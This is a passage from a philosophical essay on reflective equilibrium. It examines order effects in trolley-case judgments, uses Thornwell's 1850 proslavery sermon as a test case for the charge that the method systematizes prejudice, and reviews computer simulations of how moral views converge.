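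Some of her judgments are also open to dispute. Frances Kamm objected in 2016 that we may sometimes draft a person into the army even if we would not volunteer ourselves and would not have to. If so, it is not always wrong to impose a burden on someone that we would refuse to bear ourselves.

### The order of the cases

Thomson changed her mind about the bystander after thinking about other cases, and philosophers' verdicts on this case are unusually sensitive to what they have just read. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They recruited participants by emailing members of American university departments.

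Each person read two cases in random order. One was Switch, a version of Bystander. In the other, someone either pushes a man into the path of a runaway boxcar (Push) or drops him into its path through a trapdoor (Drop). People rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of them to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

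People gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People were also more likely to give both cases the same rating when Push came first (45 percent) than when Switch came first (24 percent).

The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. For the other philosophers the figures were 42 and 52 percent, although the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. Instructing people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the problem or already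 had a stable opinion about it.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. In one example, a disease will kill 800 people unless we act. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. On average, each program saves 200 people. When philosophers read how many people would die, 79 percent chose the gamble, compared with only 32 percent when they read how many would be saved. Among the others, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

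The evidence about principles is more mixed. In a 2012 study, the same researchers found that the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. With one order 62 percent accepted it, and with the other 46 percent. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, which is no clear difference. But answers about another principle did differ. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32 percent said that it is morally better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way, compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push.

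Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they wouldn't expect the order of the cases to affect Thomson's own ratings, but they found no level of expertise that protected people from this effect. Their study also didn't ask anyone to go back and reconcile their answers, as someone seeking reflective equilibrium would. Such a person might settle on the same view whichever case came first, but this hasn't been shown, and the order might also affect which equilibrium she reaches.

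Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that psychology is a background theory too, so a person who learns about order effects can allow for them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But knowing about the effects isn't enough, since philosophers familiar with research on framing were as susceptible as the others. It would be better to collect verdicts from many people who have read the cases in different orders, and put less weight on verdicts that vary with the order. The conditions that Rawls set in 1951 would have excluded the trolley cases on two grounds, because they are imaginary and because competent judges disagree about them.

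Psychological findings may also conflict about which judgment to distrust. Peter Singer argues that we object to pushing the man only because our ancestors evolved a strong emotional reaction to violence at close quarters, and that this reaction has no moral importance, so we should distrust the judgment about Footbridge. But the order of the cases had its largest effect on the judgment about the switch, which suggests that we should distrust that one instead. To decide how much each finding matters, we need a view about what makes a moral judgment reliable, and philosophers disagree about that too.

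### Whether the method is empty

When Singer criticized philosophers for relying on their considered judgments, defenders of wide reflective equilibrium answered that their method could take his criticism into account. Singer argues that if they can say this about any criticism, the method is "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz made a similar objection in 1982, that the method only sends us back to the usual arguments for and against each theory, and Foley made much the same complaint.

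In an essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, T. M. Scanlon admits that the charge is "largely correct". The method allows us to consider every source of justification, including those its critics prefer. But Scanlon argues that it still rules out the view that we can pick out some class of judgments or principles in advance as justified on another basis, and the view that we should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process.

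These restrictions exclude Kant's defense of truthfulness, for example, because he gave judgments about cases no weight. Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare also tried to justify moral views without relying on considered judgments in this way. Scanlon's answer fits less well with Rawls's filters, because they exclude some judgments before the process begins. This is another reason to treat the filters as background theories that we can revise.

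But a method can exclude some views about justification and still give us little help in choosing between moral principles. More detailed versions of the method help more. Under Rechnitzer's six conditions, Thomson couldn't give up her judgment about the bystander merely to be consistent, and her final position still needed more support. Someone could reject those conditions, and Rechnitzer would then have to defend them. But Thomson's position would have been acceptable at either point under a method that let us believe whatever we liked.

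## The defence of slavery and the charge of systematized prejudice

A calm and well-read man in South Carolina in 1850 could be as sure that he was entitled to own slaves as we are that he wasn't. Suppose he carefully brought his principles and judgments into agreement. If reflective equilibrium justifies moral beliefs, it seems to justify his. Several philosophers have concluded that the method only puts a person's existing prejudices in order.

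### Belief and credibility

Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs more coherent improves them only if some of them are credible for a reason other than coherence. Reports of observations are, but for moral beliefs, he wrote, "no reason has been offered" for thinking that the strength of a person's belief matches its credibility (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

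If I seem to see a dog in the garden, there is probably a dog there, because otherwise I probably wouldn't seem to see one. But a child who grows up among slaveholders will probably come to think slavery permissible whether or not it is. A hundred such judgments add nothing by agreeing, just as witnesses add nothing if they would name John whether or not he was at the robbery. If each judgment were instead just 5 percent more likely when the principle it supports is true than when it is false, and the judgments were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the principle is true by about 130. So reflective equilibrium could work with judgments that are only slightly credible, provided they don't all come from the same upbringing.

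Peter Singer made a similar complaint in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). He suggested that many of our considered judgments may come from religions we have abandoned, from warped attitudes to sex, or from customs that helped some earlier society survive. If so, he thought, we would do better to forget them and start from moral axioms as close to self-evident as we can find. In his 2005 argument about the footbridge, he extended this suspicion to judgments that we owe to evolution.

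R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that philosophers who build a system from their firmest opinions have no authority for it beyond those opinions, which they have not justified. People could defend two contradictory systems in this way, and that would show only that they had grown up in different moral surroundings.

A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that every method needs starting points, and even Singer's axioms have to seem true to someone. But this doesn't settle which starting points to trust.

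### A sermon in Charleston

*The Rights and the Duties of Masters* is one of the more careful published defenses of slavery. The Presbyterian theologian James Henley Thornwell preached it in Charleston in 1850, at the dedication of a church for black worshippers.

Many defenders of slavery simply listed Bible passages. Robert Dabney, a Virginia theologian, cited the curse on Canaan, the example of Abraham and the law of Moses, and argued that Christ never condemned slavery. Opderbeck (2017) explains that southern preachers had to cite the Bible carefully because their congregations would check. Thornwell relied mainly on one passage, in which Paul tells servants to obey their masters and masters to give them what is "just and equal". He tied this passage to a general theory of society.

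His position, together with some beliefs that other defenders often added, was roughly as follows:

- Considered judgments: a master who starves or cruelly beats a slave does wrong, a slave who disobeys does wrong, and a master does no wrong merely by keeping slaves.
- Principles: people must perform the duties of their position in society, and must treat others as they would have a right to expect in the others' place.
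- Background theories: the Bible is the word of God and regulates slavery without condemning it, a master owns a slave's labor and not the slave's person, and a society without ranks will fall into disorder. Other defenders added that slaves were content and that they couldn't manage in freedom.

Thornwell accepted that slaves were fully human. He attacked scientists who claimed that the races had separate origins, and insisted that black and white people shared one nature. We therefore can't refute him just by pointing out that slaves are people.

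### Running the narrow method

Narrow reflective equilibrium requires only that Thornwell's principles fit his own judgments. The most obvious difficulty is the Golden Rule, since no master would want to be a slave. Thornwell answered that the rule can't require us to give people whatever we would want in their place, or a judge would have to release every prisoner. He said it requires us to give them only what we would have a right to expect. He was right about the judge, but abolitionists and slaveholders disagreed about whether a slave has a right to expect freedom, so the rule doesn't change his position.

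A second difficulty does force a change. Thornwell's church taught that everyone should read the Bible and that marriage is for life. South Carolina had prohibited teaching slaves to read since 1834, and its law allowed a master to sell a husband away from his wife. To resolve this contradiction, some southern ministers called for laws to protect slave marriages and for an end to the bans on teaching slaves to read. These reforms would have made slavery milder and easier to defend.

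The claim that a master owns only labor is also hard to apply to a slave's newborn child, who has not come to owe labor in any of the usual ways, through a contract, a debt or a crime. But Thornwell could compare the child's duty to the duty children owe their parents, which nobody agrees to either. His first principle already covers duties of that kind, so again he would not have to revise his position.

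The slaveholder may still feel uneasy when he sees a trader lead a child away from its mother, without being sure that anyone has done wrong. Under Rawls's requirement of confidence, he should discard this hesitant judgment before he begins. Knight's objection to that requirement is especially serious here, because this judgment may be the only one that could have led him to a better moral view.

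### Running the wide method

Wide reflective equilibrium requires Thornwell to consider rival principles too. One is that all people have an equal right to liberty, which he would have known from the Declaration of Independence. He can consider it seriously and still reject it, because he is surer that the Bible permits slavery than he is of anything in the Declaration.

Abolitionists also challenged Thornwell's reading of the Bible. Exodus prescribes death for anyone who steals a man and sells him. Slaveholders replied that the law of Moses elsewhere allows the purchase of slaves from foreign nations, and that they had bought or inherited their slaves, not stolen them. This is a weak answer, since we don't usually let people keep stolen property just because they inherited it. But Thornwell could say that old wrongs lapse, a principle most landowners also rely on.

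The debate did change people's views, but in different directions. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how an old consensus among Protestants that slavery was a tolerable evil broke down. Some opposed it more and more forcefully, while others defended it in increasingly idealistic terms. Thornwell would have found little in the philosophy of his day to challenge his views. According to *Slavery's absence from histories of moral and political philosophy* (2024), slavery was a regular topic in university courses on moral philosophy from the sixteenth century until abolition, but the leading textbooks tended to treat it very conservatively.

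The factual beliefs are easier to attack. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has studied how people came to condemn slavery, discusses one of them in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than northern wage workers, whose employers would dismiss them whenever trade was bad. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves.

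In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright attributed the escapes to a disease, which he named drapetomania. If the disease existed, contented slaves might run away too, so the escapes would not be evidence of discontent. But Cartwright had no good evidence for the disease apart from the escapes he wanted to explain away. Daniels's independence constraint counts against positing the disease, as it did against Ruth's theory of responsibility. An honest slaveholder therefore has to give up the belief that slaves are content.

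Thornwell could accept that enslaved people were discontented and still defend slavery. His argument from Paul never depended on their contentment, and he could say that people often resent their duties. To reach abolition, he would have to change his mind about what the Bible teaches or how much authority it has. Perhaps he would have done so if he had examined every argument, as the ideal form of reflective equilibrium requires. Nobody knows, and our finding the abolitionists' arguments better doesn't guarantee that he would have.

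Thornwell also couldn't easily have heard them. According to Richards, a scholar of constitutional law, the repression of free speech deprived the South, and for a long time the whole nation, of reasonable public discussion of the evils of slavery. In 1835 a Charleston mob took abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them. So a defender of the wide method can fairly say that Thornwell never completed it. But he could not have completed it by thinking harder about what he already believed, because he needed other people to supply what was missing.

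### What changed people's minds

In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy, as white abolitionists practiced them, did little to change the minds of slavery's defenders. Both sides accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God but disagreed about how these applied to slavery. Asking masters to imagine themselves as slaves failed for much the same reason. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favor the abolitionists either, because many of them shared their opponents' belief in authority, reverence for the Bible and racial prejudice.

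Her explanation is that power distorts moral thinking. People who can force others to obey them find it hard to tell what they want from what is right. When a principle threatens them, they bend the principle or the facts, often without noticing.

Anderson's best example is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French philosopher who opposed slavery. He accepted that slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it over decades. Tam writes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Condorcet imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he accused these same masters of rape and murder. He wanted no such delay in granting women their rights.

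We could see this as a success for reflective equilibrium, since the method requires us to compare the two cases. But Condorcet could have replied that the cases differed because immediate emancipation was dangerous and votes for women were not. The comparison would have raised the right question, and he would have relied on imagined facts to answer it.

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson calls reasoning about imaginary cases "simulated deliberation". Even when we deliberate carefully about a real decision, experience often surprises us and we regret what we did. She thinks we should trust our verdicts on imaginary cases even less, because we don't have to live with the results.

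In her view, contention did help, meaning protest and resistance that make it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. Slaves walked off plantations, broke tools, ran away and published accounts of their lives. Abolitionists organized petitions and boycotted sugar. She gives two reasons why this worked better than argument alone. The powerful rarely listen until they can no longer impose their wishes. The oppressed also have to show "in deed and not only words" that they want the rights they demand and are fit to exercise them. Black soldiers' service in war, for instance, made it harder to maintain that they were incapable of freedom. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who had tended to ask for pity and protection instead of equal legal and political rights.

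Freed people went on correcting their allies after emancipation. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in how people might work without slavery. White observers, including abolitionists, saw that food production fell and that freed people refused to work long hours, and concluded that they were lazy. But according to Tam's summary of Anderson, the freed people were growing food for themselves instead of sugar, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They were also being their own bosses, which the same observers admired in white farmers.

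Anderson seems right that the masters were unlikely to discover all this alone, but some members of slaveholding families did turn against slavery. Angelina Grimké, who grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston, moved to Philadelphia and in 1836 published an appeal to southern women that argued against slavery from the Bible. Moral argument helped change her mind, though she also drew on the cruelty she had seen at home.

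Tam raises a different objection, based on Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807. Most of the people who founded the societies, signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons, and slaves in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the campaign. This limits Anderson's claim that the oppressed must take part, as do laws against cruelty to animals, since animals took no part in securing them. Tam also argues that many Britons already knew the trade was wrong but tolerated it because everyone else did, and that the campaign succeeded by persuading them that the trade disgraced the nation. If so, they did not mainly need better moral reasoning.

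Contention also can't show by itself who is right, since slaveholders resisted too, and fought a war rather than give up slavery. To treat the slaves' resistance as better evidence, we need a principle about whose refusal counts. Anderson (2024) supplies one in *A epistemologia da justiça*, where she holds that an arrangement is unjust if it would lose its support without force or false claims. Slavery fails this test, but Thornwell would have rejected the test because he thought that God assigns people their duties whether they accept them or not. Anderson has to defend it as a moral principle, and it is hard to see how she could do so without relying on some considered judgments.

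### Leaving out people with something to gain

Rawls can say that Thornwell should never have started from his judgment about masters. Thornwell owned slaves, so he stood to lose a great deal if slavery was wrong.

The most natural reply, excluding the judgments of everyone with a stake in slavery, would remove the slaveholders' defence of it, which was the most damaging judgment, but also the judgments of the slaves, who had more to gain than anyone. The people left would often know little about slavery. It would be better to separate what slaves reported from their verdict on slavery. A woman who says that an overseer whipped her and sold her son is giving evidence about what slavery does, and her interest in freedom is no reason to ignore it.

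Most white southern families owned no slaves in 1860, and many supported slavery anyway. We could say that they gained status from having people beneath them. But if Rawls's filter counts gains of that sort, it excludes nearly every white southerner, and a white southerner who applied it would have to suspend judgment and ask outsiders. The filter can therefore remove Thornwell's support for slavery, but without other people's evidence it gives him little reason to oppose slavery.

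### Correcting the facts

Anderson's essay on justice suggests a more promising reply. She argues that people in political disputes often share basic values and disagree about facts. For example, slaveholders would have had little reason to claim that their slaves were happy if they had thought that misery didn't matter.

She adds that our moral feelings don't all come from an ideology. Babies too young to speak show concern for strangers in distress and prefer people who help to people who hinder. An unjust society therefore has to block these feelings, for example by teaching that its victims are dangerous or that they like their condition. Correcting such claims lets the feelings return.

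This partly answers Brandt, because some of a slaveholder's reactions, perhaps including his unease about the child and the trader, may have had a source other than his upbringing. But a feeling that appears early in life isn't necessarily reliable. We would still need a reason to trust sympathy more than, say, an early preference for familiar faces, and Brandt could again ask for that kind of support.

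In 1839 abolitionists published a collection of evidence that included notices from southern newspapers, in which masters described runaways by their scars and brands. Slaveholders could have read those notices in the newspapers themselves, but to correct their views they also needed someone else to put the notices together and ask what they meant.

Hare's own method depends on the same facts. In a 1979 article on slavery, Hare, who had done forced labor as a prisoner of war, imagined an island whose slaves lived better than the free people on a neighboring island. He conceded that his utilitarian theory could favor keeping slavery there. He thought real slavery was wrong largely because people with such power over others nearly always abuse it. A slaveholder who disputed that claim could therefore have accepted Hare's whole method and still kept his slaves.

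### Judgments that are already justified

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed the objection with a more extreme case in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined a person whose considered judgments include a duty to kill people at random from time to time. He is calm, informed and confident when he makes this judgment, and he gains nothing by it. If he follows the method perfectly and still keeps the judgment, it seems absurd to call his belief justified.

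The case doesn't specify what else he believes, and a person with ordinary feelings about death and loss would have trouble reconciling this duty with them. But Kelly and McGrath's argument requires only that someone could do so, and Thornwell's example shows that real people have done something similar with fewer strange beliefs.

Carl Knight compares such a person to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable findings while apparently following scientific procedure. We don't blame the procedure. The comparison helps up to a point, but experiments and rival laboratories can show that the creationist is wrong, and we would need something similar to show that the killer is. Yuri Cath suggests instead that strange conclusions may not be unreasonable for someone who starts from such strange beliefs. If we say this about the killer, we also have to say it about the slaveholder.

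Scanlon answers that a person may search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. When someone else's equilibrium differs from ours, he advises us to find out where our reasoning diverged. We may have started with different judgments, revised them differently or considered different principles, and we can ask who did better at that point. If we find nothing wrong with either person's reasoning, both views may be justified.

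Thornwell and Grimké are worth comparing because both knew Charleston and both argued from the Bible, but they disagreed about what the Golden Rule requires of a master. We can say that Grimké did better, because Thornwell assumed in his reading of the rule that slaves have no right to freedom, so Scanlon is entitled to deny that Thornwell was justified. But Thornwell could make the same comparison and decide that the Quakers had misled Grimké in Philadelphia. We rely on our own judgments when we condemn his equilibrium, and Scanlon's advice doesn't give him a reason to share them.

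Kelly and McGrath discuss another proposal, which is to admit only judgments that are already justified. This would exclude the random killer's belief and might also exclude Thornwell's belief about masters. But somebody has to decide which judgments qualify. Thornwell would have said that Scripture justified his, and could have excluded the abolitionists' judgments on the same ground. The rule works only if there is some other way to tell which moral judgments are justified, and the reply to Brandt would then depend on that other test.

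Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject the rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think we should decide what counts as justification during the process, while considering all the relevant theories. A weaker rule would exclude only judgments that contradict themselves or depend on a factual mistake. That seems reasonable, but in Thornwell's case the rule would again work only if someone found the mistake.

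### Asking other people

One person's judgments may all come from one upbringing, so one remedy is to collect judgments from people with different upbringings. Philosophers call this public reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several versions of it.

In Rawls's later work, people with different religions and philosophies each seek their own equilibrium, and he hoped they would converge on the same political principles for different reasons. Slavery is a discouraging case for this hope, since Protestants who shared a Bible moved further apart over it.

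Other philosophers ask people what they think. For a book on disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Julian Savulescu and colleagues have proposed using survey data in a similar way. Alice Baderin would leave the theorizing to philosophers but use the public's judgments about particular cases, partly because philosophers' own judgments may already depend on their theories. A philosopher can still reject what the public thinks, but she thinks one who always does so isn't seriously trying to reach equilibrium.

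The result of a survey about slavery would have depended on whom the philosopher asked. A survey of white voters in South Carolina in 1850 would have strengthened Thornwell's confidence. But slaves made up about 58 percent of the state's population, and a survey that included them might well have gone the other way. Of all the replies, this one would have challenged him most, but only because it adds the judgments of people he had left out. It also requires him to accept that their judgments count. He had some reason to accept this, since he believed that slaves shared his nature, but he could have answered that servants are poor judges of a master's rights.

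Asking wouldn't have been enough if people were afraid to answer. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, told in his 1845 autobiography of a slave who met a white stranger on the road. The stranger asked whether his master treated him well, and the man said no. The stranger was his master, who owned so many slaves that they didn't all know him by sight. A few weeks later he sold the man to a trader from Georgia. Douglass wrote that this was why slaves nearly always told strangers who asked that they were content.

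## Computer simulations of the adjustment process

A computer can run a simplified version of reflective equilibrium thousands of times from different starting points, which gives some idea of how much the starting point matters. We can't test this directly by giving Thornwell a different upbringing and seeing whether he would still have defended slavery.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built the model that most of these simulations use. They wanted to show that the method, which critics had called too vague to assess, could be stated exactly and without contradiction. Their model separates a person's judgments from the theory meant to account for them, as Goodman and Rawls did, whereas Thagard's coherence program sorts all claims together.

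### The model

The model has a fixed pool of sentences, including the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid inferences between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, whether general or particular. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict each other in less obvious ways. Her theory must be a fully consistent set of principles from the same pool. Its content is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

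The main example has seven sentences with no subject matter. They could be about lying, for instance:

- s1: Lying is always wrong.
- s2: An act is wrong exactly when it does more harm than good.
- s3: It is wrong to tell a patient a comforting lie about her chances.
- s4: It is wrong to lie to the murderer at the door.
- s5: It is wrong to lie to a hospital to get your brother a transplant ahead of his turn.
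- s6: It is all right to tell a friend that you loved his terrible soup.
- s7: It is all right to break a lunch date to help an injured stranger.

The first principle, s1, implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. It leaves s7 open, because breaking a lunch date isn't lying. The second, s2, implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. It leaves s3 open if we don't know whether comforting lies do more harm than good. The two principles can't both be true, because they have contradictory implications about the murderer and the soup.

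The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Account is how well the theory's content matches the commitments. For each of the n sentences in the pool (not counting negations), we add a penalty of 1 if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and 0.3 if the theory takes a position where the person has none. If these penalties add up to D, then

account = 1 − (D/n)²

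Faithfulness is how much of the starting point survives. We add a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, and nothing for new commitments. If these penalties add up to E, then

faithfulness = 1 − (E/n)²

Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. For a theory with p principles and m sentences in its content,

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)²

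An empty theory scores 0. Any theory with a single principle scores the maximum of 1, even if nothing else follows from it. Freivogel (2023) acknowledges in *Virtuously Circular* that this is a shortcoming.

The total score is a weighted average, in which the three weights add up to 1:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The process alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
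2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.

If several options tie for best, the person keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. She stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because there are finitely many combinations and every change raises the score.

She may not reach the best combination of theory and commitments, however, because she changes only one of them at a time. In the example, she chooses among 1,163 possible theories in one step and 2,186 possible sets of commitments in the other, but these make more than 2.5 million combinations. A combination is a global optimum if no other scores higher. A global optimum is also a full equilibrium if its commitments are exactly the theory's content.

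### Resolving a contradiction

In example B, a person we can call Beth starts by accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5. She thinks acts are wrong only when they do more harm than good, but she also condemns all three serious lies, including the one to the murderer. Her commitments are inconsistent, because s2 implies that lying to the murderer isn't wrong. Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

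Suppose Beth adopts s1 as her theory. It contradicts s2, for a penalty of 1, and takes two positions that she doesn't yet hold (s1 itself and the negation of s6), for a penalty of 0.3 each. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6/7)², or 0.948. Here is how s1 compares with two other theories:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.948 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
| s2 | 0.828 | 1 | 1 | 0.940 |
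| s3, s4 and s5 | 0.980 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.855 |

The third theory lists three of her judgments. It fits her commitments best, but it scores lower than s1 because it needs three principles. Beth adopts s1, which has the highest score of all possible theories.

Next she revises her commitments. If she accepts everything that s1 implies, including the negation of s2, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)², or 0.980. Her score is then 0.998, compared with 0.993 if she keeps s2 and accepts the rest. So she gives up s2, and the process stops in a full equilibrium. Beth ends up with Kant's rule and his verdict on the murderer because s1 accounts for three of her four original commitments and s2 for only two.

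This result depends on the weights. Freivogel shows that if we exchange the weights for account and faithfulness, the best combination has Beth adopting s1 as her theory while still accepting s2. She would then believe that lying is always wrong and also hold a principle that permits some lies. This contradictory state scores 0.998, the same as the consistent one did under the original weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that a person's views are justified, or even consistent, so the definition of a full equilibrium requires more.

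### Two equally good results

In example C, Clara starts with commitments s3 to s7. She condemns the three serious lies but sees nothing wrong with praising the soup or breaking the lunch date. These commitments are consistent, but no single principle accounts for all of them.

Two theories tie for the best score at the first step. One combines s1 with s7, and the other combines s2 with s3. Suppose Clara happens to choose the second. She adjusts her commitments to fit it, and so decides that it isn't wrong to lie to the murderer. At the next step she finds that her theory scores higher without s3, because the gain in systematicity outweighs the loss in account. She then drops s3 from her commitments too, and ends with s2 and its consequences.

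If she had chosen the other theory, she would have ended with s1 and its consequences. Both results are full equilibria with a score of 0.992, but they agree on only one of the seven sentences, s5. If Clara starts out disapproving of the lie about the soup, there is no tie and she always ends with s1.

It is odd that Clara gives up her objection to comforting lies. Nothing in her theory contradicts it, and she drops it only because keeping it would require a second principle. A defender could give systematicity less weight, but would then have to say how much less. Beisbart and colleagues see the need to specify this weight as a useful discovery, since philosophers had said little about how to weigh simplicity against fit.

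They also checked whether the process usually works as well as it does in these examples. They ran it from 500 random starting points with the same inferences and weights, and 95 percent of the end states were global optima. Of those, 75 percent were full equilibria, or about 71 percent of all runs. They then ran the original examples 500 times with random weights, and 88 percent of the end states were global optima. Of those, 65 percent were full equilibria, or about 57 percent of all runs. So adjusting one half at a time finds a high score fairly reliably, at least in a problem this small.

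### Whether different people converge

Clara could have reached either of two opposed views from the same starting point. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) measured how often this happens and how often people with different starting points end up agreeing. The study generated 13,000 random sets of inferences among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. Freivogel chose weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness because they often led to full equilibria.

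About half of the 26,000 starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77 percent led to only one, so most people in the model would not face Clara's problem. Agreement between people was less common. In 2,444 pairs of starting points, each point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 27 percent of these pairs both points led to the same one.

Two people can also agree more than they did without agreeing completely. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical. The share of compatible pairs rose from 18 to 57 percent when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, but only from 13 to 23 percent when the weight was 0.10. Demanding simple theories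 seems to increase agreement by leaving people fewer theories to choose from.

Part of the rise in compatibility occurred because some pairs became compatible only once each person had resolved the contradictions among their own commitments. Starting commitments that contradict each other can't be compatible with anyone else's, but a full equilibrium is always consistent.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. Ten simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a series of answers to yes-or-no questions. For a lie, the questions might be whether it saves a life, whether it spares everyone else from harm, whether the listener lacks a right to the truth, and whether there is no honest alternative. A principle covers a central case and every case that differs from it by no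 more than a set number of answers. If the central case has four yeses and the limit is one difference, the principle covers five of the sixteen possible cases.

Some cases come with an intuition for or against them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a person can suppress the intuition, change the central case, change the limit or put off the decision. Nobody may reverse an earlier verdict or put off the same case forever. These rules guarantee that everyone eventually reaches an equilibrium.

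When the ten simulated people started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. They agreed more when they all started with the same principle, but the more intuitions they had, the further they drifted apart, because each conflict gave them another chance to respond differently. They came close to full agreement only when they also considered the cases in the same order, had equally many intuitions, tended to resolve conflicts in the same way and agreed on which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to share so much, and suspect that when people do agree, it is largely because they talk to each other.

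Another member of the research group behind the first model used it to study Rawls's hope that citizens with different religions and philosophies would accept the same political principles. Each simulated society had four general moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. The 70,000 runs covered all 70 possible combinations of logical connections between the doctrines and the political conception. Citizens accepted the political conception in 35 percent of runs. The share was zero when none of the doctrines had any connection to it and 74.5 percent when all four implied it.

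This fits Rawls's assumption that a doctrine must support the political conception and not merely tolerate it. But the design makes that result hard to avoid, because citizens began with everyday judgments that had no direct connection to politics, so only a doctrine could give them a reason to accept the political conception. Even 74.5 percent is short of a consensus. If ten citizens each had that chance of accepting the conception independently, all ten would accept it only about 5 percent of the time. But citizens of one society share the same arguments, so their decisions would probably not be independent.

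These conclusions conflict less than they seem. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count two people as agreeing only if they reach exactly the same equilibrium, and by that standard most of Freivogel's pairs disagree too. His more hopeful conclusion comes from weaker measures, compatibility and similarity. Agreement is also easier between two people than among ten.

The remaining difference comes from how the models work. In the first model, a person sees every sentence at once, can take back any judgment and gets a higher score for a simpler theory. In the second, early verdicts are permanent and nothing rewards simplicity, so a small initial difference can grow. Real moral thinking resembles both models in part. We meet cases one at a time, and their order affected the judgments of the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, but we can also change our minds about old cases, as Thomson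 did.

### Disagreement and relativism

Critics have argued that if people can reach different equilibria, the method justifies anything. Freivogel tested two versions of this objection by running the adjustment process from all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 random sets of inferences.

One version, on which there are about as many equilibria as starting points, turned out to be false. In a typical case, the 870 starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to only 22 different ones. On the other version, for every equilibrium that includes a given claim, there is another that includes its negation. This was true of every sentence in all 30 sets.

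We could have predicted the second result without a simulation. Someone who starts out accepting any self-consistent sentence and exactly what follows from it can adopt that sentence as her only principle. Her theory then matches her commitments perfectly, has a single principle and requires no change to her starting point, so she gets a score of 1 whatever the weights are. A slaveholder whose judgments all followed from one principle would get a perfect score without having to revise any of them. Few people's views are so tidy, but the model gives credit for tidiness regardless of its source.

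Freivogel doesn't think this is a serious problem, because equilibria are always provisional. He points out that Scanlon, among others, wants people to take known disagreements into account. If two people discover that they have reached drastically different views, they should suspect that at least one of them hasn't finished.

Suppose two people start with Clara's commitments and one ends with s1 and the other with s2. If they follow Scanlon's advice and look for the point where their reasoning diverged, they will find a tie that each broke at random. Neither did better than the other, so Scanlon could say that both are justified. But it would be strange for either to remain sure about the murderer after learning this. It seems more sensible for them to keep s5, which both accept, and suspend judgment about the rest.

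The advice is less helpful when people start with different judgments, as Thornwell and an abolitionist would, because the score doesn't measure whose judgments were better. The models also don't test whether a conversation between such people would help, because the simulated people never learn what anyone else thinks.

### Whether the method is too conservative

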